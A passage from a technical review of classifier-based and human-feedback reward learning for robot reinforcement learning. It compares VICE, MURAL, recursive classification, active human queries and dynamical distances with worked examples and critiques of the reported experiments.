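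In another experiment, they replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5. Every step then earned the same positive reward, which gave the policy no information about the task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must keep hopping without falling, this policy still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright was enough to keep collecting reward. A good score on such a task may be due more to the sign of the reward than to anything the classifier has learned.

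The absorbing state is harder to use with success images, because isolated images don't show an episode ending. In Kostrikov and colleagues' version, the absorbing state is also the same after a success as after a fall, so only the rewards before the episode ends can distinguish the two outcomes.

A simpler fix is to give all attempts the same length. Fu and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward can't change the best policy when the length is fixed. If an attempt has to stop early, the software can repeat the last frame's reward for the remaining steps. In the mug example, finishing then has the highest total reward under all five formulas. With log p, the total is about −8 for finishing, −69 for hovering and about −460 for knocking the mug off the table.

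### Success at every step or at least once

Adding up log p has a precise meaning. If the classifier's probabilities are correct and independent from step to step, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the mug is on the coaster at *every* step. Fu and colleagues call this the ALL query. Their ANY query uses the probability of success on *at least one* step:

ALL = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

ANY = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

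Here T is the number of steps. Two attempts of ten steps show the difference:

| Attempt | Sum of log p (ALL) | Chance of at least one success (ANY) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every step | −23.0 | 65% |
| 0.9 once, 0.01 at the other nine steps | −41.6 | 91% |

ALL ranks the steady attempt higher because the nine poor steps lower the other attempt's score so much. ANY ranks the attempt with one good step higher. ALL therefore suits tasks such as balancing or holding an object in place, and ANY suits tasks such as throwing a ball into a bin. ANY ignores what happens after a success, so a robot could push the mug onto the coaster and then off again. Fu and colleagues also describe an AT query, which counts success only at a chosen time, such as the end of the attempt.

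ANY is not a sum of separate rewards, so standard algorithms need a change. Working backwards from the last step, the chance of success from step t onwards is

B_t = p_t + (1 − p_t) × B_{t+1}

which means that the robot either succeeds now or fails now and still has the chance that remains.

ANY treats the steps as independent, which can inflate its estimate of success. If a mug stands still next to the coaster for 100 steps and scores 0.1 each time, the chance of at least one success under ANY is above 99.99%. But all 100 scores are for the same arrangement, so repeating them shouldn't raise the chance of success. With long attempts and a slightly uncertain classifier, ANY can therefore reward lingering too. Setting low scores to zero or checking only a few well-separated frames would reduce this effect.

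Fu and colleagues compared the two queries using hand-set probabilities that fell with distance from the goal. The simulated two-legged runner HalfCheetah had to reach a position, and the robot arm Lobber had to throw a block to a target. The table gives distances over five trials, with the reported spread in brackets.

| Task and query | Average distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ANY | 1.35 (0.20) | 0.97 (0.46) |
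| HalfCheetah, ALL | 1.33 (0.16) | 2.01 (0.48) |
| Lobber, ANY | 0.61 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Lobber, ALL | 0.59 (0.11) | 0.36 (0.21) |

The averages are almost equal, and ANY had a smaller minimum distance to the target, as the theory predicts. But the evidence is weak because the Lobber difference of 0.11 is smaller than either spread, and the HalfCheetah row probably contains an error or mixes two measurements. Its minimum distance under ALL is larger than the average, which is impossible if both describe the same attempts.

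When VICE learned the probabilities from success examples, choosing the ANY or ALL query made little difference. With ANY, the final distances on the maze, ant and pusher tasks were all within 0.03 of the ALL results given earlier. In these tasks the robot can stay at the goal once it gets there, so the two queries mostly favour the same behaviour.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) contrasts this family of methods with a more direct one. Success conditioning uses a single update to shift the policy towards the actions taken in successful attempts. It needs only the final outcome, so the designer doesn't have to choose a reward for each step, but it can't learn from a policy that never succeeds.

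### Why a good classifier gives no direction

None of these formulas can add information the classifier doesn't have. A mug 5 cm from the coaster and a mug 50 cm away are both failures, so training pushes both scores towards 0. The better the classifier fits its labels, the less the scores differ. If one score is 10⁻⁵ and the other is 10⁻⁷, their values of log p differ by 4.6, but the labels don't determine which mug gets the higher score.

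*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a maze in which the robot starts in one corner and the success examples lie in the opposite one. Early in training, the classifier can separate the robot's states from the success examples with a sharp boundary anywhere between them, and the reward is flat on the robot's side of that boundary. Generative adversarial networks have the same problem when a perfect discriminator leaves the generator no gradient to learn from.

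Stopping the classifier's training early, or penalising large weights, makes its decision boundary smoother, but the resulting reward can increase in the wrong direction. In the maze, VICE's reward was higher at places with a shorter straight-line distance to the goal, so the robot got stuck behind a wall.

### Blending images with mixup

Singh and colleagues smoothed their classifier by training it on blended images and labels, a method that *mixup* (2017) introduced. A blend of 70% of a success image and 30% of a failure image gets the label 0.7. This encourages the classifier's output to change gradually between the training examples instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

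The proportion λ follows a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every proportion is equally likely. As α approaches 0, almost every blend is a single image, as in ordinary training.

In simulation, mixup with α = 1 greatly helped Singh and colleagues' robot open a door and pick up a ball, but it slightly hurt performance on pushing a mug. The results may have varied because a blended image doesn't show an intermediate state. Blending an image of a mug at the edge of the table with one of a mug on the coaster produces two faint mugs, not one mug partway there. If the classifier's input were the mug's position, the blend would be a real position between the two. Mixup makes the reward from images smoother, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward rises along the robot's path.

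Mixup also changes what p means. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) works through an example with two inputs, one positive a quarter of the time and the other three quarters. Ordinary training reproduces these proportions exactly, but training with mixup produces a different classifier. An engineer who adds mixup should therefore choose any threshold on p again.

### Rewarding unfamiliar states with MURAL

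Li and colleagues' method, MURAL, gives unfamiliar states a middling score instead of a score near zero. To score a state, it asks how easily the classifier could learn to call that state a success or a failure:

1. Add the state to the training data as a success, retrain the classifier and record the probability q₁ that it now gives to success.
2. Add the state as a failure instead, retrain and record the probability q₀ that the classifier gives to failure.
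3. Use q₁/(q₁ + q₀) as the reward.

If the state is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can learn either label, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reward is about 0.5. If the state resembles hundreds of known failures, one new success label can't outweigh them, so q₁ stays low and the reward is small.

When there are only a few possible states and the classifier learns a separate score for each, the result is an exact formula. Let G be the number of times a state appears among the success examples and N the number of times the policy has visited it. After the extra success label, the share of successes is q₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). After the extra failure label, the share of failures is q₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The reward is therefore

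q₁/(q₁ + q₀) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2)

| State | G | N | Ordinary classifier, G/(N + G) | MURAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never seen | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 |
| Failure visited 8 times | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Goal not yet visited | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Goal visited 20 times | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An ordinary classifier gives 0 to every failure the policy has visited, however rarely. MURAL's reward falls a little with each visit, which pushes the policy towards states it hasn't tried. If the classifier is a neural network, it also generalises between similar states, so an unfamiliar state that resembles the success examples tends to score higher than one that resembles known failures.

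The last row shows that MURAL doesn't remove the problem of successes among the negatives. A goal that the policy has visited as often as it appears in the examples scores no higher than a state the policy has never visited. The novelty bonus also has a drawback on a real tabletop, because the first time the mug lies on the floor, that state is unfamiliar and could earn a reward of about 0.5.

Retraining a network twice for every score is far too slow. Li and colleagues measured 15 to 21 seconds per state, or four to six hours for a round of 1,000 steps. They therefore use *meta-learning*, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new data. They train it on many small problems, each consisting of the data set plus one of its own states labelled as a success or a failure. This produces starting weights from which a single training step gives nearly the same answer as full retraining. To score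 a new state, MURAL runs one such step for each label, which takes about 0.009 seconds. A round then takes 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 for an ordinary classifier.

The single step also has to account for the new state, even though it is only one example among thousands. Li and colleagues include the new state in every training batch at a reduced weight and give more weight to training examples close to it.

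### What the MURAL tests cover

Li and colleagues tested MURAL in seven simulated environments: two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robot hand that moved an object. Each had 150 success examples and five training runs. MURAL learned faster than VICE and usually ended with a higher success rate. It also beat a version of VICE that added a bonus for visiting new states.

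The success examples did more than encourage general exploration. In one analysis, MURAL visited only about 70% of the possible states during training, concentrating on those that led towards the goal. When Li and colleagues removed the success examples from MURAL's classifier and added its output to an ordinary classifier's reward, performance was poor.

MURAL was also tested on a maze whose coordinates were scrambled so that neighbouring places no longer had similar inputs. It still solved the maze in most runs, though it did better on the original maze. VICE did not solve the scrambled maze in most runs. These results fit the theory, since scrambling leaves only the bonus for rarely visited states.

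These results don't show that MURAL works with cameras, because its classifier received the full state of the simulation or, for the robot hand, only the object's position. MURAL's weighting also depends on the distance between inputs. Distance is meaningful for positions, but two photographs of the same mug under different lighting can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a success and a near-miss. Li and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work.

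### Predicting future success directly

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* introduced recursive classification, which trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the robot will succeed *later* if it takes action a in state s. A state with the mug far from the coaster can score well if the policy usually gets the mug there, even though the image looks nothing like success.

The training data consist of success images and stored steps, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′. For a success image, the label is 1 and the weight in the loss is 1 − γ. For a stored step, the method first calculates the classifier's odds at the next state, where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there:

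w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))

The step then gets the label γw/(1 + γw) and the weight 1 + γw. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.25, the label is about 0.198, which corresponds to odds of 0.2475, slightly lower than the next state's 0.25. Repeated updates carry information backwards from the success images over many steps. Ten steps before the state with odds of 0.25, the odds would be about 0.226. VICE would label all of these states 0.

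The odds estimate the probability that the task is complete at a random future moment, with nearer moments more likely:

odds(s, a) = (1 − γ) × p(success | s) + γ × expected odds at the next step

This objective differs from both ALL and ANY because it counts how long success lasts. With γ = 0.99, a policy that gets the mug onto the coaster in ten steps and leaves it there scores 0.90, while one that pushes it off again after one step scores 0.009.

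The policy chooses actions that raise C, so it needs no separate reward. When there are only a few possible states, the update converges and is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning method with the reward (1 − γ) × p(success | s). As with VICE, this interpretation depends on an assumption about how the person came across the success images.

The robust variant drops that assumption and plans for the least favourable case. It maximises the sum over all states of

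√(p₊(s) × ρ(s))

where p₊ is the share of success images that show state s and ρ is the share of the policy's discounted future visits. This is the same as minimising the *squared Hellinger distance*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If half of the images show a book in the left slot and half in the right, a policy that spends all its time at the left slot scores √0.5, or 0.71, and one that divides its time equally scores 1. The paper has no separate algorithm for this. Its experiments keep collecting data with the current policy, which has a similar effect.

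### Recursive classification against VICE and PURL

Recursive classification did best on all seven of the paper's simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. None of the competitors, including VICE and PURL, made any progress on bin picking or hammering. The strongest competitor, SQIL, made progress only on the two easiest tasks. SQIL is an imitation method that gives a reward of 1 to the success examples and 0 to everything else. Like recursive classification, it doesn't learn a separate reward model, which suggests that removing this step helps.

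The comparison has some weaknesses. PURL ran with an assumed class prior of 0.5, which was far too high for a policy that never succeeded. Recursive classification normally trains two classifiers and uses the lower prediction, but for bin picking it needed the higher one. These details could explain part of the gap, but probably not why every competitor failed on the same two tasks.

Some tasks needed very few examples. Performance was similar with 100 success examples for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for opening a drawer. The method failed when given frames from whole demonstrations, because it treats every positive example as showing a finished task.

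With camera images, recursive classification learned to reach objects in new positions and of new sizes, and it was the only method to make progress on clearing an object off a table. But it and all its competitors failed on image versions of the seven main tasks. Its predictions are also poorly calibrated: when it predicts a 30% chance of success, the robot may succeed far more or less often than that. Its predictions can train a policy, but because of this poor calibration they shouldn't be used to measure how often the robot succeeds.

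### Future success in 2026

The reward model eVTA₀ also predicts eventual success, but it is trained on labelled rollouts. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* proves that, in the ideal case, learning each step's value from the next step's value recovers the true success probability exactly, even though only the last step has a label.

A probability of eventual success is always positive, so using it as the reward at every step could encourage the robot to linger in promising states. Rewarding the change in probability between steps avoids this. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and later to 1, the changes add up to 0.8 however long the robot waits in between, and moving back and forth adds no net reward.

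*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) derives a reward for each step from successful attempts and proves that this reward can't make failure score higher than success. If success is still possible with H − h steps left, the best continuation receives a total reward of at least 1 − λβ(H − h), where λβ limits the penalty per step. A step that makes success impossible leads to a total of −λβ(H − h), which is lower by at least 1. With 50 steps left and λβ = 0.01, the first total is at least 0.5 and the second is exactly −0.5. The proof assumes that each action has one definite result, which is only approximately true of a real gripper. The method also needs each attempt to be correctly labelled as a success or failure, so it still depends on a person or a reliable classifier.

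### Choosing a form

| Situation | Suitable reward | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations are available and the finished state is easy to recognise | Threshold, ending the attempt at the first success | Test for false positives |
| Success images only, and the result should last | log p with mixup | Fix the attempt length and set a floor |
| The classifier retrains on the policy's own states | Log-odds, or VICE's f | Fix the attempt length and measure success separately |
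| One brief success is enough, as in a throw | ANY | Ignore low scores |
| The goal is hard to find and the simulator provides positions | MURAL | Exclude dangerous states |
| Success images and plenty of stored experience | Recursive classification | Start with simple tasks if the input is images |
| Every attempt has a reliable outcome label | Change in the predicted chance of success | Check the predictions on new attempts |

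For most real robots, the threshold is the sensible default, because demonstrations can provide the guidance it lacks and its errors are easy to inspect. Using log p makes the most sense when there are no demonstrations. MURAL and recursive classification address the lack of guidance more thoroughly, but their best results come from simulations that supply exact positions.

An engineer can test any reward formula before training by recording a quick success, a slow success, a long hover near the goal and a quick failure, and adding up the reward for each. If the hover or the failure has the highest total, the policy will probably learn that behaviour.

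## Asking a person for labels during training

If a classifier gives a misplaced mug a score of 0.97, all of these formulas will reward the mistake until someone corrects the classifier. Singh and colleagues had their software ask a person for corrections while the robot practised. At fixed intervals, the software picked one recent camera image, and the person said whether it showed the finished task. The classifier then trained on the answer. They chose the interval based on the expected length of training and the number of answers they were willing to give, which was 25 to 75 per run on the real robot.

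### Why the highest score

The software shows the person the image with the highest classifier score among those recorded since the last query. This is unusual. In active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling, a common rule is to pick the example the classifier is least sure about, with a score near 0.5.

Suppose that since the last query, the arm has blocked the camera once, giving an image that scored 0.5, and the mug has stood in front of the coaster, giving an image that scored 0.97. Every other image scored below 0.1. The uncertainty rule would select the blocked view for the person to label. The highest-score rule would select the image of the mug, and if the person answered "no", that would remove a reward that the policy was about to learn to collect.

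Singh and colleagues give two reasons for their rule. First, many uncertain images have little to do with success, so labelling them wastes the person's time. Second, the policy is trained to reach high scores, so the errors it exploits are false positives, which can only occur where the score is high. In one example, a robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker, but the policy found a peculiar arm position that the classifier scored at 1.0. The uncertainty rule would never pick that image, because a score of 1.0 leaves no uncertainty.

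The rule can miss successes that the classifier scores low. Suppose all the success images show the book in the left slot, and the classifier gives a book in the right slot only 0.2. A near-miss on the left that scores 0.6 will always be queried first, so the person may never get to label the right slot as a success. The policy also has little reason to return to that slot. Spending some queries on randomly chosen final frames would help. If 5% of attempts ended with the book in the right slot, 20 random final frames would include at least one of them about 64% of the time.

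### What an ideal query would reduce

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, worked out which states deserve a label when the experience is already recorded and only the rewards are missing. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

fixed term + (2α / (1 − γ)) × √(average of σ² over the best policy's visits)

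Here σ is the reward model's uncertainty about a state, and α sets the width of the confidence bounds. The fixed term depends on the recorded experience, so labels can't change it. Labels help by reducing uncertainty about states that the best policy would visit.

The simplest case is a model that learns a separate reward for each state. If the best policy spends a share μ of its time in a state that already has n labels, one more label for that state reduces the average σ² by μ / ((n + 1)(n + 2)), according to the formula with its regularisation constant set to 1.

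| State | Share of the best policy's visits | Labels so far | Reduction from one more label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in the middle of the coaster | 20% | 4 | 0.0067 |
| Mug at the coaster's edge | 2% | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Mug on the floor | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The classifier is as uncertain about an image of the mug on the floor as about one of the mug at the edge, but labelling the floor image doesn't help because the best policy never drops the mug.

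The states that the best policy will visit aren't known in advance, so SURE, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, substitutes the states that currently look most valuable. It then selects for labelling the uncertain states from which the policy can reach them. Zhang and colleagues warn that following current value estimates alone can mislead when the reward model is wrong. Singh and colleagues' rule is less vulnerable to this because it selects the suspiciously high-scoring state itself rather than a state on the way to it. But it ignores uncertainty, so it can repeatedly select the same kind of obvious success. SURE's analysis also assumes a fixed data set, whereas a practising robot can seek out new false positives.

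### RAQ and VICE-RAQ

Singh and colleagues built two methods on these queries. In RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries), the classifier trains only on images that a person has labelled. Its training data starts with an initial set and grows with every answer, yes or no. The reward is log p. RAQ doesn't use the unlabelled rollouts, which make up over 99% of what the robot records. With 25 queries, the person can point out at most 25 false positives, and the policy has a few hundred steps between queries to exploit the next one.

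VICE-RAQ adds the same queries to off-policy VICE. Every state in the replay buffer serves as a negative. A "yes" adds the queried image to the positives, while a "no" changes nothing because the image is already a negative.

RAQ relies on the person's "no" answers to remove false positives. In VICE-RAQ, the learner's rollouts do this, and the person supplies the positives that VICE lacks. VICE sometimes needed several thousand success images to avoid overfitting. Showing the person the highest-scoring image still makes sense in VICE-RAQ, but mainly because that image is the most likely to be a real success.

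A confirmed success also stays in the replay buffer, so the classifier trains on the same image with both labels. This lowers the image's score only slightly. Suppose the person has confirmed ten successes, which join 80 photographs as positives, the buffer holds 6,000 states, and training batches contain equal numbers of positives and negatives. The image then makes up 1/90 of the positives and 1/6,000 of the negatives, so an optimal classifier would give it a score of about 0.985. Successes that nobody confirmed are a larger problem, because they remain wrongly labelled as negatives.

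Even so, a few confirmations could help a lot, because they come from the robot's own practice. Suppose the lighting reveals which images come from the photo session, and a tenth of the buffer shows real successes. A classifier that relies on the lighting would score everything from practice near 0. If ten confirmed successes make up 11% of the positives, the odds an optimal classifier gives a success during practice rise to 0.11/0.10, a score of about 0.53. Failures stay near 0, so the reward can guide the policy again. This assumes that the classifier learns what the ten images have in common rather than memorising them.

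### The robot experiment

Singh and colleagues compared both methods with off-policy VICE and a fixed classifier on a real robot arm. Each task started with 80 success images. A person was asked for a label every 250 steps for pushing and shelving, and every 500 for draping, so they labelled at most about 0.4% of the steps. The table gives the success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Practice | Queries | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
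|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the mug onto the coaster | 6,200 steps, 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape the cloth over the box | 25,000 steps, 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put the book on the shelf | 19,000 steps, 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

VICE-RAQ succeeded in all 30 trials. RAQ, which uses labels alone, never succeeded on the bookshelf task, though VICE sometimes did. VICE, which uses rollout negatives alone, never succeeded on the mug task, though RAQ sometimes did. These results are the best direct evidence that labels and rollout negatives work well together.

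But this is weak evidence. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a trained policy's success rate, since a policy that truly succeeds 75% of the time would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. More importantly, Singh and colleagues don't report how many times they trained each method on the robot. If they trained each one only once, the gap between 0% and 60% could come partly from a lucky or unlucky run.

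They also don't report which failures the fixed classifier was trained on. As in the 2018 tests, its poor results are therefore weak evidence of how a classifier trained on deliberate near-misses would perform.

VICE-RAQ also had more positives than VICE. On the mug task, its queries could add as many as 25 success images to the original 80. The experiments did not include a version of VICE that started with 105 photographs, which would have shown whether the extra images helped because there were more of them or because they came from the robot's own attempts. The experiments also did not include random or uncertainty-based queries, so the argument for showing the highest-scoring image is sensible but untested.

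### What the simulated tests add

In simulation, Singh and colleagues trained every method five times on each task. They gave each method ten success images and also tried a true yes/no reward.

On the pushing task, VICE and VICE-RAQ succeeded in all five runs, while RAQ, the fixed classifier and the true reward succeeded in only some. Adding queries to VICE made no visible difference here, whereas it did in the robot experiment with the mug. On door opening, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success in every run. VICE and RAQ each failed in some runs and did about equally well overall, and the fixed classifier and the true reward failed in all but one. VICE-RAQ was also clearly the best at picking up a ball, and VICE did slightly better than RAQ.

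Combining the methods therefore mainly improved reliability. VICE could learn the door task from rollout negatives alone, but not every time. VICE's graded scores also worked better than a true yes/no reward, as they had on the ant and pusher tasks in 2018.

The number of queries varied a great deal between tasks, so the "few dozen labels" of the robot experiment is not a general figure. Singh and colleagues' published settings for the door task amount to about 30 queries over 300,000 steps. For picking, they queried every 1,000 steps, and the training curves extend to 800,000 steps, or about 800 queries.

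### Correcting the classifier by hand

More recent systems tend to have a person watching the robot anyway, so the person can make corrections without being asked. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator does this with a foot pedal. Whenever the operator corrects a false positive or a missed success, the software adds the new label and retrains the classifier.

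With the pedal, the operator can mark a success that the classifier scored at 0.2, which Singh and colleagues' rule could miss, but someone has to watch every attempt. With this classifier, the paper's method opened a cabinet about 90% of the time after 15 minutes of practice, 10 to 20 minutes sooner than two other reinforcement learning methods. However, the paper describes the operator-corrected classifier as critical for all the reinforcement learning methods it compares, so the faster learning doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

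*EvoHIL* accepts corrections in only one direction. The robot gets a reward when the person confirms a success or when the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 for two frames in a row. Only frames the person confirms become positives, so if the classifier detects a real success first, the attempt can end and the success can enter the training data as a failure. This could happen more often as the classifier improves.

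The paper describes the resulting bias with a simple equation:

p(confirmed | image) = q × p(success | image)

where q is the chance that the person confirms a real success. If q is the same for every image, the scores come out too low but keep their order. If the person is quicker to confirm successes on the left than on the right, even the order can change.

Each new classifier must score a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) of at least 0.92 on the held-out test. If it passes, the system moves the working classifier only a tenth of the way towards it. Unlike off-policy VICE, the system doesn't recalculate rewards already in the replay buffer, so earlier false positives keep their rewards.

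One test changed the scene twice during training. On a candy-pushing task, the updated classifier's agreement with the person's confirmations recovered after each change and ended near 96%, while the original classifier's fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing would achieve. On stowing a medicine box, agreement was 91% for the updated classifier and 40% for the original. The comparison favours the updated classifier because it uses the same stream of labels that this classifier trains on.

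Success rates are better evidence. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of pushing trials, compared with 70% without the updated classifier, and in 73% of stowing trials, compared with 47%. Each figure comes from one selected policy. Because the lighting and scenes changed, the gain probably came as much from adapting the classifier to new conditions as from reducing false positives.

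### How many labels a run needs

At the pace of Singh and colleagues' robot, a question came up about every 3.6 minutes on the mug task, 4.8 minutes on draping and 2.4 minutes on the bookshelf. Each answer takes seconds, but the person has to stay within reach for hours, so the number of labels understates the demand on them. Asking the questions in one batch every hour would be more convenient, but the policy could then exploit each new false positive for up to an hour.

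A person can also judge every attempt, as in HIL-SERL's Jenga task. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, a person marks the outcome of each attempt during practice. Each task gets 10,000 steps of practice and attempts last at most 400 or 500 steps, so a run needs at least 20 labels. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) also learns from one outcome per attempt. Its first three rounds use 300 attempts, and an operator takes over in about half of the failures. After further rounds, its best policies succeeded 92% of the time on a pencil-pouch task, 88% on a paper-bag task and 38% on a snack-bag task.

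Bad rewards during an attempt can make a robot perform worse even when a person labels the outcome correctly. *The Right Kind of Wrong* combines the person's label with a reward model's estimate of progress at each step. On a cup-stacking task, the unadapted model estimated that about half the task was done before any cup had moved. Training with this model reduced the success rate from 45% to 5%, even though a person had labelled every outcome.

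More labels aren't always better either. Adapting that reward model with ten labelled rollouts per task improved its ranking of new attempts about as much as adapting it with five hand-guided recordings. With 20 rollouts, it ranked them worse than with no adaptation. Training time grew with the amount of data, so the longer training, rather than the extra labels, may have caused the drop. Either way, a reward model is worth testing on held-out attempts after each batch of labels.

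Choosing when to ask can reduce the number of labels needed. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the robot's progress to decide when to request feedback. On a task of picking up a cube, it reached 100% success with about half as many queries as a version that always asked. Without human feedback, the success rate was 61%. Asking at random times made learning slower and less stable. Singh and colleagues' fixed schedule asks as often during the first clumsy attempts as when the policy begins to find high-scoring states.

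The labels can also be useful after the run, since Wan and colleagues point out that human verdicts serve as training data for cheaper checkers. Some systems now use such a checker in the person's place. In 30,000-step training runs on three real-robot tasks, *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) used a learned reward instead of having a person press a key to mark success. But RoboReward, another learned reward model in the same tests, struggled to tell near-successes from successes, and the operator had to keep intervening. *Robometer* (2026) found that in cluttered scenes RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot handled the wrong object. Asking a person to label the highest-scoring image would be a good way to catch that error.

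## Self-supervised rewards and the labels they save

A reward conveys which outcome the person wants and how far the robot still is from it. Success images show the outcome, and VICE, mixup and MURAL are all designed to extract some information about distance from the same images. But the robot's own rollouts already record how long it takes to get from one state to another. After an hour of pushing a mug around a table, a robot has plenty of data on how many steps it takes to move the mug ten centimetres, even if nobody has chosen where the mug should go.

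### Learning distances from rollouts

The software knows how many steps lie between any two frames of the same rollout, so a network can learn to predict that number without human labels. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, call the prediction a *dynamical distance*. It is the average number of steps the current policy takes to get from one state to another, counting only rollouts that visit both in that order. For states s_i and s_j at steps i and j of a rollout, with i no later than j, training minimises

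loss = ½ × average of [d(s_i, s_j) − (j − i)]²

Once someone has chosen a goal g, the reward in state s is −d(s, g).

For example, let A be the mug at its starting point, B the gripper touching it, C the mug halfway to the coaster and D the mug on the coaster. In one rollout the robot goes A, B, C, D. In another it loses contact and starts again, giving A, B, A, B, C, D. If every pair of frames counts equally, the best prediction is the average number of steps.

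| State | Steps to D, first rollout | Steps to D, second rollout | Learned distance to D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 and 3 | 3.67 | −3.67 |
| B | 2 | 4 and 2 | 2.67 | −2.67 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A success classifier would label A, B and C as 0, but here the reward rises at every stage. The same network also gives rewards for other goals. If the person wanted the mug at C, the distance from A would be 2.67. However, neither rollout goes from D back to C, so the data don't determine the distance from D to C.

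Learned distances reflect the routes the robot can take. In a simulated S-shaped maze, the distances learned by Hartikainen and colleagues' method accounted for the walls, whereas VICE's reward led the robot to get stuck behind a wall in a similar maze.

The distances also depend on the policy. Once the robot stops losing contact with the mug, the distance from A to D falls to 3, so the network has to train on recent rollouts. The policy can still learn from older experience. The network underestimates long distances, because a 200-step rollout contains no examples of a journey that takes 300 steps. Hartikainen and colleagues didn't find this a serious problem. They also tried estimating each state's distance using the next state's estimated distance, much as recursive classification does for future success, but this failed on a simulated valve-turning task.

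### Why the nearest state can be the wrong choice

The simplest way to use the distances, always moving to the state closest to the goal, can fail. Hartikainen and colleagues give an example with two routes. The short route has one intermediate state, from which the robot reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into a trap it can't leave. The long route has two intermediate states and always works. The short route has a distance of 2 whatever p is, because the network learns only from rollouts that reached the goal. Even if p were 1%, the robot would take the short route and fail 99% of the time.

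Their remedy is to treat the distance as a cost at every step and minimise the sum. Leaving out the starting state, the long route's total is 2 + 1 = 3. The short route's total is 1 for its intermediate state, plus the trap's distance for each step spent there. If p is 50%, the trap's distance is 5 and 20 steps remain, the short route's expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 20 × 5 = 51, so the robot takes the long route.

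This only works if the network predicts a large distance for the trap, and the rollouts provide no data for that, since none went from the trap to the goal. If the network predicted 0.1, the distances along the short route would add up to 2, and that route would look better again. The attempt also has to run to its full length. If falling into the trap ended it and the missing steps counted as zero, the short route's total would be only 1. The reward log p has the same problem with early endings.

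Hartikainen and colleagues prove that when each action has only one possible result, minimising the summed distances leads to the shortest path. If each round fully optimises the policy against the previous policy's distances, the new policy reaches the goal at least as fast from every state. Once no state improves, the policy is optimal. There are no risky routes in such a world, yet moving greedily towards the nearest state still failed on the simulated valve, for reasons they say they don't fully understand.

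### Turning a valve with ten choices

Distances don't determine which goal is worth reaching. In some experiments, Hartikainen and colleagues had the software always choose the state furthest from the start as its goal. Simulated robots learned to run and to balance a pole with this rule, without any human input. For a real robot working at a table, the same rule might select a state no one wants, such as a mug ending up in the far corner of the room.

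A person chooses the goal to steer the robot toward a particular outcome. They see the final frames of the last ten attempts alongside the current goal, and type the number of the image closest to what they want. That image becomes the new goal. The robot acts at random for the last tenth of each attempt, so it explores around the goal and sometimes ends up a little closer to the desired outcome. The person can then choose that final frame as the next goal.

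They tested this on a real robot hand with nine joints, which had to turn a valve by 180 degrees using 32 × 32-pixel images. The person made one choice every 10,000 steps, or about every 24 minutes, ten in total during the first four hours of an eight-hour run. The final valve angle was about as accurate as with VICE, which had 20 success images, and with a manually shaped reward based on the true angle.

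This is good evidence that a few choices can replace a small set of photographs, but the task suits the method unusually well. The valve has one correct angle, little else in the picture changes, and nothing can fall off the table. The person also needs some attempts to make progress, because if none moves the valve, all ten final frames look the same. Li and colleagues gave distance learning the true goal state on simulated tasks with hard exploration, and still found it less efficient than MURAL.

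### Learning the whole reward from preferences

Comparisons can also teach the entire reward, with no distances involved. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model predicts a reward r for every step. It learns from the assumption that people prefer clip 1 with probability

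P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If clip 1's total is higher by 1, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to fit the actual choices, while the policy learns from the current rewards and produces new clips.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the reward that Christiano and colleagues learned worked nearly as well as the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the policy sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, for example, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. A success classifier that is never updated has a similar weakness.

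The learner has to use these comparisons to work out both what the person wants and what counts as progress. With dynamical distances, it learns what counts as progress from unlabelled rollouts, so it should need fewer queries. Hartikainen and colleagues tested this on simulated running and balancing tasks, with a program choosing in place of a person.

| | Dynamical distances | Christiano and colleagues' method |
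|---|---|---|
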